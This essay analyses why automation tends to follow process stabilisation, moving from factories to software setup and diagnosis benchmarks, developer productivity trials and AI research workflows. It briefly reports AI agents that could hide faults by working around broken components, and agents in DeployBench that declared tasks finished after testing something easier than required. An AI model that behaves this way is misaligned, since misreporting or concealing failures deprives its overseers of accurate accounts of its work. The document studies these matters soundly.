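In some industries, machines do nearly all of the production work before the process is stable. Ford's engine plant in Cleveland, which opened in 1951, had a line of transfer machines almost 400 metres long that carried out hundreds of operations on engine blocks. Jürgens reports that the line needed one supervisor and two maintenance workers. Although the plant was new, Ford had been machining engine blocks without handwork since before the First World War, so its engineers knew most of what could go wrong.

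Modern chip factories, or fabs, automate production before the process is stable. Machines carry out every step on the wafer, and overhead vehicles move the wafers around in sealed pods. This is true of the first trial batches as well as full production, because people would contaminate the chips and couldn't perform the steps by hand anyway. But people still do most of the work of finding out why the chips fail, so even an almost fully automated fab depends on them during ramp-up.

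Simulation now lets engineers do some of this debugging before a line is built. In virtual commissioning, they connect the line's real control software to a computer model of the machines and run it through normal operation and deliberate faults. If a robot moves before a clamp has closed, they can find out without breaking either one. Such errors may account for much of the trouble on a new line. On Tesla's May 2018 call, Doug Field, then its head of engineering, said that many large gains in speed had come from software changes, with no new hardware. But a simulation includes only the physics its builders put in. Engineers would probably learn from it that Tesla's mat robot had the wrong coordinates, but not that fibreglass is hard to grip.

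Newer robots also take less time to set up. In June 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics On-Device, an AI model that controls two-armed robots. The company reported that the model could adapt to a new task after 50 to 100 demonstrations, which replace most of the programming of individual movements. Its examples included folding clothes and fitting an industrial belt, which both involve the flexible materials that earlier machines could not handle. If robots learn as quickly on real production lines, factories will have less reason to delay automation.

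Carmakers are trying robots in final assembly again. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) describes about 50 new robot arms that help attach components at GM's Factory Zero, the old Hamtramck plant where the painting robots once sprayed each other. The Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift* describes the new arms as "cobots", designed to work alongside people. GM added them to a line that was already making cars. This follows the gradual approach that Ingrassia and White recommended, so it doesn't test whether robots could handle a new line from the first day.

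### How much do factories automate today?

Many factories haven't automated at all, early or late. Manufacturing Dive quotes Brian Gerkey, chief technology officer of Google's robotics software company Intrinsic, as saying that 80 percent of American manufacturing facilities have no automation. Intrinsic sells to such factories, and the figure counts a small workshop the same as a car plant. Even so, the International Federation of Robotics estimates that factories worldwide installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than twice as many as ten years earlier. American installations peaked at 44,000 in 2023.

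AI has spread unevenly too. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, about 29 percent of manufacturers were using AI or machine learning across a plant or a network of plants, and 24 percent had deployed generative AI. About 41 percent planned to prioritize investment in factory automation over the next two years.

None of these figures separates new processes from settled ones, so they can't show directly whether automation lags during ramp-up. Stefan Nusser, Intrinsic's chief product officer, told Manufacturing Dive that most automation suits standardised, repeatable work, and that some processes run for only a short time after all the effort of setting them up. This could explain a lag.

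## Why does automation tend to come after a process has settled?

Firms have at least four reasons to automate a process late. A firm recovers the cost of setting up a machine only if the job lasts long enough. People may not yet be able to write down the procedure the machine should follow. A new process also produces many faults that the machine's designers didn't foresee. And removing a machine's last few errors can cost more than paying a person to catch them. Any of these could explain why factories rely on people during ramp-up, but the reasons have different implications for AI agents.

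### Setup costs and frequent changes

Let F be the cost of setting up a machine, including design, programming and testing, and let s be the amount it saves on each unit compared with manual work. After N units the firm has gained sN − F, so it breaks even at

N* = F / s

If a robot costs $200,000 to set up and saves $4 a unit, the firm must make 50,000 units before the robot pays for itself. At 10,000 units a month, that takes five months.

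Now suppose that engineers keep changing the process. Each change makes a fraction φ of the setup useless, and the firm has to pay for that part again. With k changes, the break-even volume becomes

N* = F × (1 + kφ) / s

Three changes that each scrap 30 percent of the setup raise the break-even point to 95,000 units. Three changes that each scrap the whole setup raise it to 200,000 units, or 20 months of production. If a change scraps the whole setup every four months, the robot never pays for itself, because the line makes only 40,000 units between changes and needs 50,000 to recover the cost of each setup.

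Engineers rarely know when the next change will come. If a change that scraps the whole setup has probability p each month, a setup lasts 1/p months on average. The robot saves $40,000 a month, so it is worth having only if p is below 20 percent. Early in ramp-up, the line may make 2,000 units a month, which reduces the saving to $8,000. The robot is then worth having only if p is below 4 percent, but changes are most frequent during this period.

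*The Comparative Advantage of Educated Workers in Implementing New Technology* (Bartel and Lichtenberg, 1985) cites an account of product life cycles by Louis Wells that fits this reasoning. In his account, firms use little machinery relative to labour while a product is new, because its design changes often. They invest heavily in equipment once they have a stable way of making it.

For an AI agent, F is mostly the cost of writing instructions, giving the agent access to the right files and tools, and checking its first results. If this takes an engineer two hours at $100 an hour, and the agent also saves $4 a unit, the firm breaks even after 50 units. A change in the process costs another $200 at most. In a factory, the firm would still have to buy grippers and conveyors, but software work needs no such equipment.

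The saving per unit is less certain. It equals the cost of the labour the agent replaces, minus the cost of computing and of checking the agent's work. If checking takes a person as long as doing the job, the saving is zero or negative, and the firm cannot break even at any volume. Cheap setup therefore removes one obstacle to early automation, but the firm still has to decide how far it can trust the results.

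### Procedures that nobody can write down yet

Even if setup were free, dedicated automation would still need a procedure to repeat. Richard Nelson, Merton Peck and Edward Kalachek, quoted by Bartel and Lichtenberg, described much the same path from exploration to routine as Ramos and Canals did. When transistors were new, for instance, chemical engineers had to constantly watch the vats where the crystals grew. Once they had perfected the process, less educated workers took over. Similarly, many of the first computer programmers had doctorates in mathematics, but by the 1960s companies were hiring high school graduates.

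In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on the people who run automated plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone will do them.

During ramp-up, engineers may not know the steps of a job, or they may not know some fact about the process, such as why today's chips are failing. A conventional robot can't start without the steps, but an agent can work them out from a description of the goal. To find out why the chips are failing, an agent and a person would both have to run experiments. Missing facts therefore slow ramp-up whoever does the work, and give a firm no particular reason to prefer people.

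The goal may also be unclear, as in the "messy" tasks that Toner and colleagues mentioned. People who have worked together for years share many assumptions they never write down. An agent that lacks them may follow its instructions exactly and still produce something useless. Better documentation would help, but the team would have to know which assumptions matter.

### Why new technology takes skilled people

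Economists have studied the same pattern by asking which workers are most useful when technology changes. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) ranks jobs by how much they require people to adapt to change, from highly routine jobs to those that involve keeping up with improving technology. Its two examples of highly routine work are running a power saw and diagnosing a fault in a car. A mechanic may need a lot of training, but makes much the same distinctions from year to year. By this standard, much debugging is routine, even when the problem is new to the person who has it.

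Nelson and Phelps proposed that educated managers adopt new methods sooner. In the better of their two models, T is the best technology that anyone knows about, A is the technology in actual use, and h is the level of education:

growth of A per year = Φ(h) × (T − A)

Φ(h) is the speed at which practice catches up with known technology, and it rises with education. If known technology, T, grows at a steady rate λ, the gap between T and the technology in actual use, A, settles at λ / Φ(h) as a fraction of A. With λ at 2 percent a year and Φ at 0.1, known technology stays 20 percent ahead of practice. Doubling Φ halves the gap, while doubling λ doubles it, so faster progress leaves more unfinished adaptation at any moment unless people also get better at adapting. If λ is zero, the gap eventually closes at any level of education, and education has no lasting benefit in the model.

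Their evidence was that better educated American farmers took up profitable innovations earlier. They conceded that part of the correlation may be spurious, since some farmers were both educated and progressive because they came from prosperous families. The economist Theodore Schultz took the idea beyond the adoption of inventions in *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974, published as an article in 1975). A disequilibrium here is a period when people's old ways of using their land, money or time no longer suit changed conditions. Schultz thought that farmers in traditional societies made efficient use of what they had because little changed. Modernisation keeps upsetting such arrangements, and schooling is valuable partly because it helps people work out new ones.

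Bartel and Lichtenberg tested a related claim about manufacturing in a working paper, later published as a journal article in 1987. They reasoned that educated workers have an advantage while a technology is new, and that firms should need relatively fewer of them as it becomes familiar. They couldn't observe the age of a technology directly, so they used the average age of each industry's equipment. For 61 American manufacturing industries in 1960, 1970 and 1980, they estimated the share of labour costs that went to workers with more than a high school education. They then tested whether this share grew less than average in industries whose equipment had aged more than average.

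The educated workers' share was higher in industries with newer equipment. With output and the amount of capital held constant, the share was about 0.65 percentage points lower for each extra year of equipment age. In 1980, equipment averaged 8.66 years old in the wooden container industry, where the share was 30.7 percent, and 5.19 years old in electronic components, where it was 43.3 percent. The difference in equipment age accounts for about 2.3 percentage points, or 18 percent, of the gap between the two industries' shares. The estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 percent level of statistical significance, although the effect is clearer in industries that spend a lot on research, where new equipment is most likely to contain new technology. The age of buildings had no significant effect.

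Bartel and Lichtenberg acknowledged the more basic problem that their data can't distinguish a temporary need for good learners from a permanent shift towards technology that requires more education, because in any given year, newer equipment has also been bought more recently. They thought the temporary need was the main explanation. In a follow-up, *Technical Change, Learning, and Wages* (Bartel and Lichtenberg, 1988), they found that industries with fast technical change paid more to workers of the same age and education. The extra pay for education was also highest in those industries, especially for recent graduates. This fits the idea that new technology creates a demand for learning, but it doesn't show that the demand fades.

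### What happens when work becomes standard

*Competing engines of growth* (Acemoglu, Gancia and Zilibotti, 2012) models a whole economy in which this sequence repeats. A firm pays to invent a product, which only skilled workers can make at first. Another firm can then pay to standardise it, which means simplifying production so that unskilled workers can make it too. Because unskilled labour is cheaper, the second firm takes over the market from the inventor.

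Acemoglu and colleagues give the calculator as an example. In the early 1960s, five American companies dominated the industry, making expensive machines with more than 2,300 parts. After the calculator on a chip appeared in 1971, assembly involved little more than joining a chip, a display and a keyboard, and the five companies lost most of their market. Transistors changed in a similar way. Connecting the older "mesa" type required skilled manual work on an uneven surface. The planar transistor of 1959 was flat, so manufacturers could make the connections by depositing a film of metal.

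Standardisation helps growth because it frees skilled workers to work on newer products. The figures below come from applying the model's formulas to an invented economy in which one worker in five is skilled and customers can replace one product with another fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 2).

| Share of products that are still new | Output, with the same technology | Skilled wage as a multiple of the unskilled wage |
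|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 1 |
| 50% | 90 | 2 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 |

When four fifths of products are new, a fifth of the workforce has to make nearly everything, so output is low and skilled labour is expensive. But if standardisation is very cheap, inventors lose their markets almost at once and have little reason to invent. Growth is therefore highest when the cost of standardisation is moderate.

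The model concerns skilled and unskilled workers, not machines, but it suggests a useful analogy for AI. An AI system that can take over only after people have simplified a job is like a larger supply of unskilled labour. Its benefits depend on how fast people standardise the work, and it leaves them doing everything new. An agent that can also do the new work is like a larger supply of skilled labour, which in the model makes invention more profitable. Bartel and Lichtenberg's results indicate that starting up a technology takes people who learn well, which is a stronger reason to doubt machines that only repeat what they have done before than machines that can learn.

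### Faults that nobody foresaw

A machine that handles every ordinary case may save no labour if unusual ones come too often. Suppose a machine processes 60 units an hour and needs a person for ten minutes whenever something unexpected happens. If that happens once in ten units, the machine needs six interventions an hour, which occupy one person full time. If it happens once in 600 units, one person could in principle look after 60 machines. The two cases differ only in how often something unexpected happens, and a production line is closest to the first case during ramp-up.

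Bainbridge observed that a plant's normal running and shut-down may be automatic while people still handle start-up and abnormal conditions. She attributed this to how predictable the process is. Designers can't write a response to a fault they haven't imagined, and operators can't practise on it, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Operating manuals can't cover every possibility either, so operators are expected to fill in the gaps. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence".

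She also argued that automating the ordinary work makes the rest harder for people. Operators who control a plant by hand build up a picture of what it is doing and what it is likely to do next. Some used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Operators who only watch have no such picture when an alarm goes off, and their skills have faded from lack of use. They are also bad at watching, because nobody can pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display that hardly changes. Meanwhile, the control system may hide a growing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

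A blog post on software, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies these points to office work in which AI agents do the job and a person watches for problems. The comparison partly holds. A researcher who didn't write the code for an experiment, or watch it fail the first few times, will probably find it harder to explain a strange result. An agent that works around a broken component to finish its task could hide the fault, much as a control system does.

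The comparison is weaker in other respects. Bainbridge worried mainly about emergencies, in which operators have minutes or seconds to act, and she wrote that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. A research team can usually stop a failing experiment and spend a day studying it. The automation she described also couldn't respond to an unforeseen fault at all, whereas an agent can at least investigate one. How well agents do this needs testing, but if an agent correctly solved even half of the new faults, and people could tell which ones, it would halve the interventions in the example above.

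That condition is hard to meet. Bainbridge noted that if a firm uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, it makes little sense to ask a person to judge the computer's decisions. People could follow the decisions if the computer used methods they understood and worked at a speed they could keep up with, but the firm would then lose some of the speed that made automation attractive.

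### The cost of the last errors

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modelled a firm that can choose how accurate its AI system should be. They applied the model to computer vision, which covers tasks such as checking X-ray images of luggage. Slightly simplified, the firm wants to minimise

cost = W × (1 − δ × r(a)) + κ(a)

W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, and δ is the visual part of it. At accuracy a, the system saves a share r(a) of the visual work and costs κ(a) to build and run. When r is 1, the system does all the visual work. When r is between 0 and 1, it narrows down the possibilities and a person finishes the job. For example, a radiology system might reduce a long list of possible diagnoses to three and leave the choice to the doctor.

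To calculate r, Li and colleagues assumed that the time people need is proportional to the uncertainty they have to resolve. To calculate κ, they trained an existing image model further for new tasks, varying the number of categories, the amount of data and the size of the model. They then fitted a formula to the results. The formula implies the following savings in labour for a small system and a larger one.

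| Task | Small system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between 2 categories | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Choosing between 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% |

The larger system uses four times as much data and 100 times as much training computation (20 times the model size and five times the steps). On the two-category task, this raises the labour saving by less than 11 percentage points. A firm may well stop at 80 percent and keep a person for the rest.

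Li and colleagues then estimated how much automation American firms would find worthwhile. They set the accuracy required for each task at the level workers normally achieve, based on error rates reported by 3,778 survey respondents who knew the jobs. If every firm had to develop its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for only 10.8 percent of the wages paid for visual tasks (8.4 percent through partial automation and 2.4 percent through full automation). If the whole economy could share one system for each task, the total would rise to 99.6 percent, including 95.8 percent through full automation.

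Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, but this conclusion depends heavily on firms sharing little of the development cost. Removing the last errors is expensive because it takes costly development, which a thousand firms could split. In their model, then, the cost of removing the last errors is largely another setup cost, and sharing reduces it along with the other setup costs.

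Sharing a system across an industry helps least when the task is complicated or rare. Visual tasks take up 13 percent of zoologists' working time, but Li and colleagues found that even shared vision systems would save them only about 6 percent of their working time, all through partial automation. Zoologists have to tell apart more than 250 kinds of animal, whereas airport security screeners sort bags into a handful of categories, and almost all of the screeners' visual work is worth automating fully. Spotting faults on a production line in its first weeks is as hard to automate as the zoologists' work, or harder, because the faults may never have occurred anywhere else and nobody has a collection of examples to train a system on.

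The estimates don't cover language models or agents, although Li and colleagues expect the same logic to apply. They also assume a fixed list of tasks, so they don't account for new tasks that may keep appearing. They count only savings in labour, but the accuracy a firm needs also depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose an agent saves $200 by preparing a training run, and an unnoticed error wastes $50,000 of computing power. Using the agent saves money only if it makes such an error less than 0.4 percent of the time. If a $40 check catches nine out of ten errors before the run starts, that threshold rises to 3.2 percent. An agent that is wrong half the time may still be worth using where mistakes are immediately obvious and cost almost nothing, as when a program crashes on its first line.

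### Which causes apply to AI agents?

High setup costs and the need for a written procedure are problems for machines that can only repeat a fixed task. Both become much smaller when a firm can redirect an agent by giving it new instructions. Unforeseen faults and costly remaining errors have more to do with judgement and reliability, which an agent can lack even if it is easy to instruct. These problems could keep people busy at the start of new projects even if setup cost nothing.

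People who expect the lag to disappear can argue that the cost of making a general-purpose agent reliable is spread over all its users. Each improvement at finding faults helps on many projects, including ones that didn't exist when the developer trained the agent. This makes the estimate for economy-wide sharing a better guide than the one for single firms. Most faults in a new process may also be new only in their details, like the mechanic's next car. And an agent only has to perform as well as people, whom noisy experiments also mislead, as Bohn found.

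But that kind of noise is also a reason to be cautious about agents. People can easily check an agent's work in a settled process because they know what a good result looks like, but in a new process a right diagnosis and a wrong one may look the same for weeks. An agent's reliability on familiar tasks is poor evidence of its reliability on unfamiliar ones, and the people who could notice the difference may be losing their familiarity with the work, as Bainbridge warned. Some of the most valuable judgements also fall outside the task as first described. An agent told to make Tesla's mat robot more accurate might have done so without asking whether the car needed the mats. In Nelson and Phelps's model, faster progress widens the gap between what is known and what is in use, so AI that accelerates research could also increase the amount of unfamiliar work.

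A continuing lag is plausible but not necessarily permanent, because the next version of an agent may be better at diagnosing new faults. The gap that Nelson and Phelps described also depends on how quickly practice catches up with invention, and agents might speed up both equally.

If setup costs and missing procedures caused most of the lag in factories, we should expect agents to take over new projects about as quickly as established ones. If unforeseen faults and the last errors caused it, we should expect agents to take over settled work first and people to keep doing most of the work at the start of new projects, even where redirecting an agent takes almost no time or money. Software is the best place to test this, because an agent there needs no new equipment when the job changes.

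## Does automation lag in the same way in software?

Programmers automated parts of their own work long before AI agents existed. They write scripts that turn source code into a working program, install it on servers and test it every night. These scripts are dedicated automation, and their economics are much the same as a factory robot's.

### Test scripts

In *Maintenance of Automated Test Suites in Industry* (2016), Alégroth, Feldt and Kolström measured the effort of writing and updating test scripts at Saab, for an air-traffic management system of roughly 100,000 lines of code. The scripts operated the program as a human tester would, by finding buttons on the screen and clicking them. Saab had seldom used them, and they were so out of date that they no longer ran. Updating a sample of them for a new major version took 61.5 percent as much effort as writing them had. Adapting them afterwards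 to a similar version for another customer took 17.5 percent as much. One script took 145 minutes to write and 315 to update, although only the update time includes checking that the script worked.

In the break-even formula for a factory robot, these percentages are the share of the setup that a change makes useless. Three large changes would multiply the number of runs a script needs to break even by about 2.8, and three small ones by about 1.5. Saab also had little labour to save, because it spent only about 7 percent of project time on manual testing. Alégroth and colleagues estimated that the scripts would break even after 180 weeks if Saab updated them regularly, and after 532 weeks if it updated them all at once every 60 weeks. They estimated 45 weeks for a hypothetical company that spent 20 percent of its time on testing.

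These figures support the idea that scripts are more useful when a program changes slowly. They don't show that a team should wait for the program to stabilize. The study didn't compare new software with old, and its practical lesson was to update scripts in small, frequent steps.

People still do much software testing by hand, partly because they cope well with small changes. In *Estimating Return on Investment for GUI Test Automation Frameworks*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2019) point out that human testers adjust easily when developers move, rename or resize a button, whereas a script may need repair. Their method for estimating whether scripts will pay off assumes that the features under test stay stable. They also cite a survey in which only about 6 percent of software practitioners believed in full automation. An AI agent that can read the screen can also find a moved button, so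 it avoids much of this upkeep, but it still has to work out whether the developers moved the button on purpose.

### Setting up an unfamiliar project

Before people can run or change a program, they have to install the right version of its programming language, the libraries it depends on, and often a database. A mistake may stay hidden for several steps. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installed version 17 of Node, a tool for running JavaScript, without any error. Seven steps later, the project's web interface failed to start because that version of Node had dropped a feature the interface needed. Chip engineers have a similar problem when a fault in layer 10 shows up only in the finished chip.

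Early agents were bad at setting up software projects. *EnvBench* (2025) tested three methods, two of them AI agents, on 329 Python projects and 665 projects in Java or related languages. The best method set up 6.69 percent of the Python projects and 29.47 percent of the others. A few months later, *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave an agent 93 tasks on a bare Linux system. Depending on the model, the agent succeeded on 38.9 to 57.4 percent of the project installation tasks and 20.0 to 53.3 percent of the database tasks. Between 38 and 89 percent of its actions would have been unnecessary for an efficient person.

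Scores have risen a lot since then. HerAgent divides an installation into stages and saves a copy of the system after each one. If a later stage fails because of an earlier mistake, the agent returns to the copy made before the mistake. Using GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, it completed 90.7 percent of SetupBench's 54 project installations within three attempts. It completed 68.5 to 75.9 percent in any single round of attempts, and succeeded all three times on only 25 projects. The 90.7 percent figure is relevant if a team has a quick test that shows which attempt worked. Without one, the team has to trust the first result and should expect it to fail about a quarter of the time.

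Some of the improvement comes from reusing old fixes. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a library of past installation errors and their fixes. On 100 Python projects from EnvBench, the agent succeeded on 92 percent, compared with 73 percent for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code running on the same Qwen model. The two also differ in how they undo mistakes and check their work, so the library may not explain the whole gap. The library can help only because faults in one project resemble faults in others.

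Checking whether software has been set up correctly is harder than it looks. Matter (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues, in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, found that 90 percent of projects passed EnvBench's check for missing packages, but only 38 percent passed when a program tried to load the packages.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. It gave agents a published research paper, its code and a nearly empty machine, then ran a small version of one of the paper's experiments to check whether the installation worked. Some of the 51 tasks required graphics drivers or a custom operating system kernel. The best of five models, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 51.0 percent of the tasks. Of the 181 failures across all the models, 102 occurred because the agent stopped too early, often after testing something easier than the required experiment.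 Newer models will probably do better, but wrongly concluding that the work is finished is more serious than a visible crash, because nobody knows to try again.

All these projects had already worked on somebody's machine. Wang and colleagues excluded any paper whose code they couldn't get running. The agents' task was like moving a working factory process to another plant, which Hatch and Mowery found difficult, rather than starting up a process for the first time. The scores are good evidence that agents can do routine setup cheaply (about 30 cents per installation for HerAgent with GPT-5.4), but weaker evidence about work where nobody knows yet whether success is possible.

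### Finding out why a system failed

Other benchmarks test diagnosis. *OpenRCA*, which Microsoft and its academic partners released in January 2025, contains 335 failures from three large business software systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of records of what the systems were doing. To identify the cause of each failure, an agent may have to name the component at fault, the reason and the time the trouble began. At release, the best agent got 11.34 percent completely right. The *OpenRCA* page on LLM Stats, a score-tracking site, lists Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at 34.9 percent.

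Scores for diagnosing failures depend heavily on what someone has already learnt about the system. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports results for RCAFlow, an agent that can use written rules about which signs point to which fault. The table shows the share of failures it diagnosed correctly.

| System | With written knowledge of faults | Without it |
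|---|---|---|
| Bank | 40.4% | 12.5% |
| Online market | 34.5% | 10.1% |
| Telecoms | 47.1% | 15.7% |

Gopal and Krishnan also ran their own experiment on two similar installations of the online market. They studied an agent's failures on one installation, with the correct answers available, and had AI agents turn the lessons into rules. On the other installation, the rules raised the number of correct diagnoses from 11 to 28 out of 78. Rules that the same model wrote from only the names of the faults and measurements raised it to 15. Most of the gain therefore came from experience with past failures. A five-step written procedure for working through the evidence seemed to do harm. Without the rules, removing the procedure raised the number of correct diagnoses from 11 to 22, though this difference could be due to chance.

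This supports the distinction between not knowing the steps of a job and not knowing the facts. The agents didn't need anyone to specify the steps, but they did much better with facts about how that particular system tends to fail. A system in its first weeks has no past failures to learn from, so an agent's results would be closer to those in the right-hand column of the table, and perhaps a human engineer's would be too.

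Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests diagnosis on 59 incidents in Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. An agent receives a saved record of each incident and lists the components that caused it. It scores zero if it misses a cause, and 50 percent if it lists the only cause along with one component that wasn't a cause. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent, and the same generation of models scored considerably higher on Terminal-Bench, a general test of command-line work. By late November GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 56.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

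Agents are much more successful at clearly described jobs in a program that already works. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92 percent of its runs on tasks in Writebook, a working web application. Kryukov and Petrov wrote the tasks as bug reports, security findings and feature requests like those a user or developer would normally file, so somebody had already noticed and described the problem. The difference between 92 and 56 percent fits the view that finding an unknown cause is the hard part, but its size means little because the two benchmarks use different models and scoring.

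Low scores on diagnosis may also reflect the design of the tests. An engineer who suspects a component can restart it and see what happens, whereas an agent in these benchmarks has only saved records, which may not contain enough evidence to identify the cause. Without scores for experienced engineers working from the same records, it isn't clear how far the agents lag behind people. Some scores may instead be too high. *DataTrace* (2026) notes that in OpenRCA 2.0, a later version that also checks the reasoning, a large share of correct answers weren't properly supported by the evidence. An engineer who acts on such an answer may fix the failure without learning anything that helps with the next one.

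### What people give to coding agents

People still ask agents to debug, despite the agents' low scores on diagnosis. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model classified each session by the kind of work that best described it.

| Main work of the session | Share of all sessions |
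|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
| Building something new | 25% |
| Operating software, including deploying and configuring it | 17% |
| Planning, or understanding existing code | 14% |
| Data analysis and writing documents | 13% |
| Testing code and directing other agents | 5% |

Fixing probably wouldn't be the largest category if people gave agents only settled work. But the figures don't separate setup from later work. The category for operating software includes both configuring a program for the first time and monitoring one that has run for years.

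Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent on fixing fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent on operating software rose from 14 to 21 percent. This could mean that newer models write code with fewer bugs, or that they fix bugs as part of a building session. But the share would also fall to 19 percent if the number of fixing sessions stayed the same and all other sessions slightly more than doubled. The study also leaves out agents that run without a person in the conversation, which may do a lot of debugging.

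On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Their knowledge of the subject mattered most when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached a success that Anthropic could verify from the record 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. The comparison adjusts for differences in the kind and value of the work, but experts may differ from novices in other ways. The gap suggests that agents still benefit from a knowledgeable person when a project isn't working, as new production lines benefited from skilled engineers.

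### METR's trials with experienced developers

The fact that people use a tool doesn't show that it saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI tools save developers time in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large, mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools, which at the time were mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

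Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their task times by 24 percent, but it increased them by 19 percent. Even afterwards, they believed AI had reduced them by 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a reduction of almost 40 percent. People can therefore misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their work, which is a reason to be careful with surveys on the subject.

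The 19 percent slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and no longer applies. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks in total. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

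METR thinks the true savings were larger, because the follow-up missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that recent models materially speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Later signs also suggest a speedup. For example, Kwa (2026) analyses an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff add to its projects each day, although the amount of code doesn't measure finished work.

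### New projects and mature ones

Agents may plausibly reverse the factory pattern and help more with new projects than with old ones. In a new project, an agent can read all the code and has few old decisions to respect. In a mature project, much of what matters is known only to people who have worked on it for years. Evidence from before 2026 seemed to fit this view. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers with AI wrote a basic web server 56 percent faster. In their own trial, AI slowed developers down on mature projects. But they warn that the web server is an unusually simple task, and that AI models were probably trained on many similar programs.

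METR's follow-up comes closest to directly comparing newer and more mature projects. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones and some that had only just begun, but their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers. This is very weak evidence against the idea that AI saves more time on newer projects, because only ten developers returned, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, and the groups differed in more than the age of their projects.

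In DeployBench, GPT-5.3-Codex set up 53.7 percent of the research projects from 2020 or later but only 40.0 percent of the older ones. There were just ten older projects, so the gap could easily be chance. The likely reason for it is that half of the older projects needed repairs to run with modern software, compared with three of the 41 recent ones. Code that had worked for years failed because the software around it had changed.

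The age of a project and whether it works yet are therefore separate matters.

| | Likely to work soon | Failing for unknown reasons |
|---|---|---|
| New project | A small web server built in a standard way | A new kind of database that sometimes loses records |
| Mature project | A routine change to a well-tested program | A ten-year-old program on a new operating system |

The factory claim is about the right-hand column. Peng and colleagues' web server belongs in the top left because the code was new, but thousands of people had built nearly the same thing before. Building it was more like installing a standard machine in an empty building than developing a new chip process. Even a very large speed-up on such projects would show only that agents are good at starting familiar kinds of projects.

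Most tasks in METR's trials probably belong in the bottom left, because the developers chose ordinary work on projects that already ran. Neither trial reports separate results for software that had never worked. A future trial could ask developers to record, before the coin flip, whether the part of the program they would be working on had ever run correctly. If AI saved a smaller share of the time on parts that had never run correctly, this would be direct evidence that the lag exists in software too.

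## How much of AI research is setting up and debugging something new?

METR's trials covered ordinary programming, but AI research also includes deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. Nobody seems to have published a count of the hours AI researchers spend on setup, debugging and repetition. The evidence comes from accounts of single projects, interviews, and estimates of how companies use their computing power.

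### One change, from idea to finished model

One of the most detailed accounts is Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company's researchers built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The leading companies train far larger models and publish much less about how they do it, so SmolLM3 has to stand in for a frontier model here. Among other things, the team had to decide how much computer code to include in the training data.

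The idea came from earlier research that found training on code improves a model's general reasoning as well as its programming, and recommended making code a quarter of the data. To test this, the team trained the model on at most 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) instead of the full 11 trillion. They only had to change a few numbers in a settings file. Changing the model's design would have required new code, and probably some debugging before the test could run.

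The model did significantly worse on English tests with 25 percent code. With 10 percent, it did no better than with none, but the team kept that amount because they wanted the model to write programs.

Smaller differences are harder to detect. To save time, the team used only 1,000 questions from most of its tests. A model that answers half of them correctly has a score with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 2.2 points if their errors are independent, so noise would often hide a real improvement of one point, as in Bohn's experiments on wafers. Giving both models the same questions reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The team dropped one test because it was too noisy, and found that scores on another varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

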